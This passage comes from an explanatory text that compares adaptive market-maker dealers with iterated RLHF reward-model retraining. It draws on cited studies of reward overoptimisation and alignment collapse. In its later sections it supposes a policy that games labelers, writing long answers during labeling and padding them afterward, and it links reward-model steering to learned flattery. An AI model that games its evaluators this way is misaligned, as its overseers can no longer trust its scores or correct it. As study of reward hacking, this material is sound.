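| Average profit per period | 0.77 cents | −0.66 cents |
| Average error in the dealer's estimate | 0.75 cents | 4.56 cents |
| Average spread | 2.3 cents | 4.4 cents |

A learning dealer can also become overconfident. In an earlier design that Brahma and colleagues tried to improve, every trade made the dealer more certain, so it responded more slowly to a jump the longer the price had been stable. Their new dealer checks whether its last few trades would have been more likely if it were twice as uncertain. If so, it doubles its uncertainty, and later trades move the price further. A long run of purchases usually has this effect, but such runs also happen by chance, so the dealer sometimes becomes less certain without good reason.

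They compared this dealer with Hanson's automated dealer, which follows a fixed formula, in 1,000 simulations of each kind of jump. Prices ran from 0 to 100:

| | Hanson's dealer | Learning dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Small jumps: average profit | −2,457 | +2,081 |
| Small jumps: typical pricing error | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Jumps to a random price: average profit | −1,898 | +603 |
| Jumps to a random price: typical pricing error | 10.8 | 8.8 |
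| Jumps to a random price: worst loss | 8,384 | 50,184 |

In five of six experiments with student traders, the learning dealer earned more than Hanson's dealer, but in the other it lost about four times as much. Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues conjecture in *A Bayesian Market Maker* (2012) that every market maker faces a tradeoff between adapting quickly, keeping a stable price, trading readily and limiting its possible loss.

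### When informed traders help the dealer

Informed traders take money from a dealer but also push the price toward the right value. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) simulated four competing dealers who learned to set quotes by reinforcement learning. When the asset's value changed slowly, the dealers' combined final wealth averaged −1.2 with 1% of traders informed, 4.5 with 5%, and 14.9 with 90%. When the value changed faster, their average combined wealth rose from −8.0 with 1% informed to 12.8 with 100%, though not steadily.

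Wider spreads do not explain the improvement, since the share of informed traders accounted for less than 5% of the variation in average spreads. When many traders were informed, the price stayed close to the true value, but when few were, it could stay wrong for a long time and then reverse suddenly, leaving dealers with assets they had to sell at a loss. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin contrast this with a 2025 model by Barucci and colleagues, in which informed traders made the dealer worse off. The dealer in that model received a reference price from outside, so informed trades did not improve the price.

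The simulation was also unusually favorable to dealers. When the price was right, its informed traders bought and sold as often as everyone else, so dealers could earn the spread from them. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, trading stops if everyone is informed.

### Refitting the reward model

*ZeroSwap* (2023) describes a market maker that tracks an asset's outside price from trades alone, without a separate source of price data. A reward model cannot correct itself this way, because a policy that learns only from scores produces more of whatever scores well, deserved or not. The developer therefore has to collect labels, usually in a loop:

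1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. Labelers choose the better response in each pair.
3. The developer fits a new reward model to these choices, often together with those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains the policy against the new reward model, starting from either the base policy or the latest one.
5. The trained policy writes the responses for the next round.

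Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this loop with about 1,000 prompts per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the gold standard. They ran most settings eight times.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base policy, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy kept a positive gold reward at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

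Fitting each reward model to the labels from every round worked best. Fitting it to only the latest labels also beat the first round by a wide margin, even though each reward model had no more labels than the first one. This suggests that labels on the trained policy's outputs are more useful than the same number of labels on the base policy's outputs. The further benefit of pooling labels across rounds could come simply from having up to four times as many, since Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model fitted to 4,000 labels on the base policy's outputs.

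Averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds did about as well as using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, such combinations did nearly as well as pooling the labels.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Policies that continued from the latest version kept overoptimizing, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the base policy improved every round, with labels sampled in the same way. A new reward model can therefore fail to correct a policy that has already overoptimized, partly because long training reduces the variety of outputs the policy can learn from.

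A dealer loses money on every trade at a stale price, whereas a developer who restarts from the base policy loses only the labels and computing time spent on the discarded policy, unless people were already using that policy. Bad outputs during training can be useful, because labelers can learn from them which outputs the reward model scores too highly.

### When retraining makes matters worse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the loop of retraining the reward model can also fail, which they call alignment collapse. The policy's outputs determine which data the next reward model learns from, but ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed. The policy moves toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and by the time new labels correct those scores, it may have moved to other outputs that the reward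 model scores wrongly. If the reward model is too simple to represent what people want, the new data can also reinforce its errors.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if every label is right. Suppose a reward model can score answers only by awarding some number of points per page, and the best answers are two pages long. After each small change in the policy, the developer refits the reward model to the policy's current answers. The policy also receives a drift penalty of 0.1 × L² points for an answer of L pages, so lengthening the answer slightly adds 0.2 × L points of penalty per extra page.

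| Pages | Gold reward | Points per page after refitting | Drift cost per extra page | Next change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 | Longer |
| 3 | 7 | 2.3 | 0.6 | Longer |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Shorter |

The policy settles on four-page answers, which have a gold reward of 3.2. The reward model's score is exactly right at that length, so a dealer who paid it would break even. But the policy responds to differences between scores, and the reward model still scores longer answers higher. Refitting corrects the scores of the policy's current answers but provides no evidence that shorter answers are better.

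A more flexible reward model could learn that two pages are best, if it also kept the labels on shorter answers. In a simulation with ten-dimensional outputs, Gauthier and colleagues refitted a small neural network reward model after every 15 policy updates, using the 50 most recent examples. The policy first improved and then drifted away from the best output. A larger network largely prevented this drift, and so did keeping all the earlier examples. Keeping 500 examples instead of 50 did not reliably help.

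These results are compatible with those of Wolf and colleagues, whose most successful method kept all the labels and restarted the policy each round. They also show that frequent refitting is not enough by itself. Wolf and colleagues refitted far less often, once per 6,000 training steps, and still saw large improvements. The best refitting frequency remains unknown because neither experiment varied only the interval or compared the benefit of another round with the price of its labels.

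### A policy that allows for the next update

In the page example, a policy could avoid the problem by accounting for the next refit. Whatever length it chose, its score would then equal the gold reward. It would therefore choose two pages, which earn 10 points minus a drift penalty of 0.4.

Gauthier and colleagues derive a general version of this idea by treating training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. The policy should then maximize

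score + effect of labeling this output on the policy's average score.

They call the second part the parameter-steering term, because the output steers the parameters of the next reward model. Ordinary training leaves it out. Their proposed method, foresighted policy optimization, puts it back. Calculating the term exactly is impractical for a large model, so they consider only how labeling an output would change that output's own score. If the reward model learns by reducing its squared error, the adjusted score is

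score − γ × (score − gold reward) × sensitivity.

Sensitivity measures how easily training on an output changes its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ × sensitivity at 0.5, an output with a score of 8 and a gold reward of 4 gets an adjusted score of 6. An output with a score and gold reward of 7 keeps its score and now ranks above the first. An output with a score of 5 and a gold reward of 8 rises to 6.5.

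This formula requires the gold reward, which developers usually lack. A variant called lookahead estimates the correction from the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered an output's score, lookahead lowers it further, on the assumption that it is still too high. In a check against the gold reward, lookahead got the direction of the error right about 93% of the time.

The researchers tested both versions on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight responses, and the method selected the one with the highest adjusted score. A frozen copy of the original Llama model supplied a label comparing that response with one of its own. The researchers used the label to update the reward model's last layer, and trained the policy to imitate the selected response. A separate Qwen model then compared the trained policies' answers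 to 817 questions that test truthfulness:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with gold rewards vs. ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Lookahead vs. ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| Correction with gold rewards vs. lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The first result overstates what a developer could gain from the same number of labels. That method used the gold standard to judge all eight responses to each prompt, whereas ordinary retraining needed a label only for the selected one. A developer with all those labels could simply pick the best response. Lookahead is the fairer comparison, and its advantage was small. The comparison also used only one training run per method, so another run could give a different result.

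The gold reward in this experiment measured how probable a response was under the original Llama model, not whether it was true. The correction may therefore have helped by keeping the policy closer to the original model. The win rates compare trained policies only with each other, so they do not show that ordinary retraining made the model less truthful than it was at the start. The simulations show collapse more clearly, because the researchers knew the best output and could watch the policy move away from it.

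### Moving prices to profit later

A trader who expects the dealer to update can try to manipulate the price, for example by buying to push it up and then selling. In the 0-or-1 market, this loses money. Buying two units costs 0.60 and then 0.69, or 1.29 in total. Selling them back brings in 0.60 and then 0.50, or 1.10 in total. The dealer's break-even quotes already allow for what each trade might reveal, so the trader sells each unit one step below the price they paid for it.

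Manipulation might work better against a dealer that becomes more responsive after a run of purchases. A trader could buy while the price moved slowly, then sell after it had jumped. Brahma and colleagues write that their dealer's vulnerability to traders who understand its algorithm is "not yet well understood". Pushing the price around without such a plan is expensive. In one of their experiments, a student willing to buy at 100 pushed the price far from the true value but gave the dealer a profit of about 30,000.

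A policy could manipulate a reward model by writing excellent long answers while the developer collects labels. The next reward model might then learn to favor length, and the policy could earn high scores with padding. To do this deliberately, the policy would have to recognize when labeling was happening and give up some reward now for more later. Ordinary training does not directly encourage this, because it rewards each output according to the current reward model's score.

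In the game that Gauthier and colleagues analyze, foresight instead makes the policy more honest. The labels are accurate, and the outputs that determine the next reward model are of the same kind as those it will score, so an overrated output lowers its own future score. If the policy could mislead the labelers, the exact steering term could favor doing so, because it rewards any output that raises future scores. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such steering could explain why models learn to flatter people.

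### Where fresh labels help most

Updating has the greatest advantage over other defenses when a mistake is rare under the base policy but common after training. Suppose the base policy produces a certain hack once in 1,000 outputs. Then 1,000 comparisons of two outputs each would contain about two examples. If training raises the hack's frequency to 20%, 1,000 comparisons would contain about 400. Finding 400 in the base policy's outputs would take about 200,000 comparisons.

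Fresh labels can also reveal mistakes that every member of an ensemble makes. An uncertainty penalty could do little about the overuse of lists in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, but people who disliked the lists could have rated those responses lower. New labels can also lower the score of a hack without discouraging a good new kind of proof, whereas a KL penalty penalizes both.

But labels arrive only after the policy has changed, so a KL penalty is still useful between reward model updates. It can keep the policy from overoptimizing so far that a corrected reward model no longer helps. Correcting the evaluator only after the policy produces a bad output would be a poor defense if a single such output could do serious harm.

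### When labelers make the same mistakes

Updating the reward model can remove only the errors that the new labels reveal. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues, the model that supplied the labels also defined the gold reward, so the labels could not share the reward model's errors.

People who label new data can share the reward model's errors. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained. If the same people had labeled the trained policy's answers for the next round, much of the new data would have trained the reward model to reward misleading arguments.

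Suppose a reward model overrates long answers because of chance patterns in a small dataset, and overrates confident ones because its labelers do. More labels from the same labelers will gradually correct the first error but not the second. A developer might not notice the second error, because the reward model's scores will increasingly agree with new labels even as the policy keeps learning to sound confident.

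Better labels can fix this, but they take longer to produce. If a reliable check takes an hour instead of the three minutes allowed in the reading experiment, the same working time provides one-twentieth as many labels.
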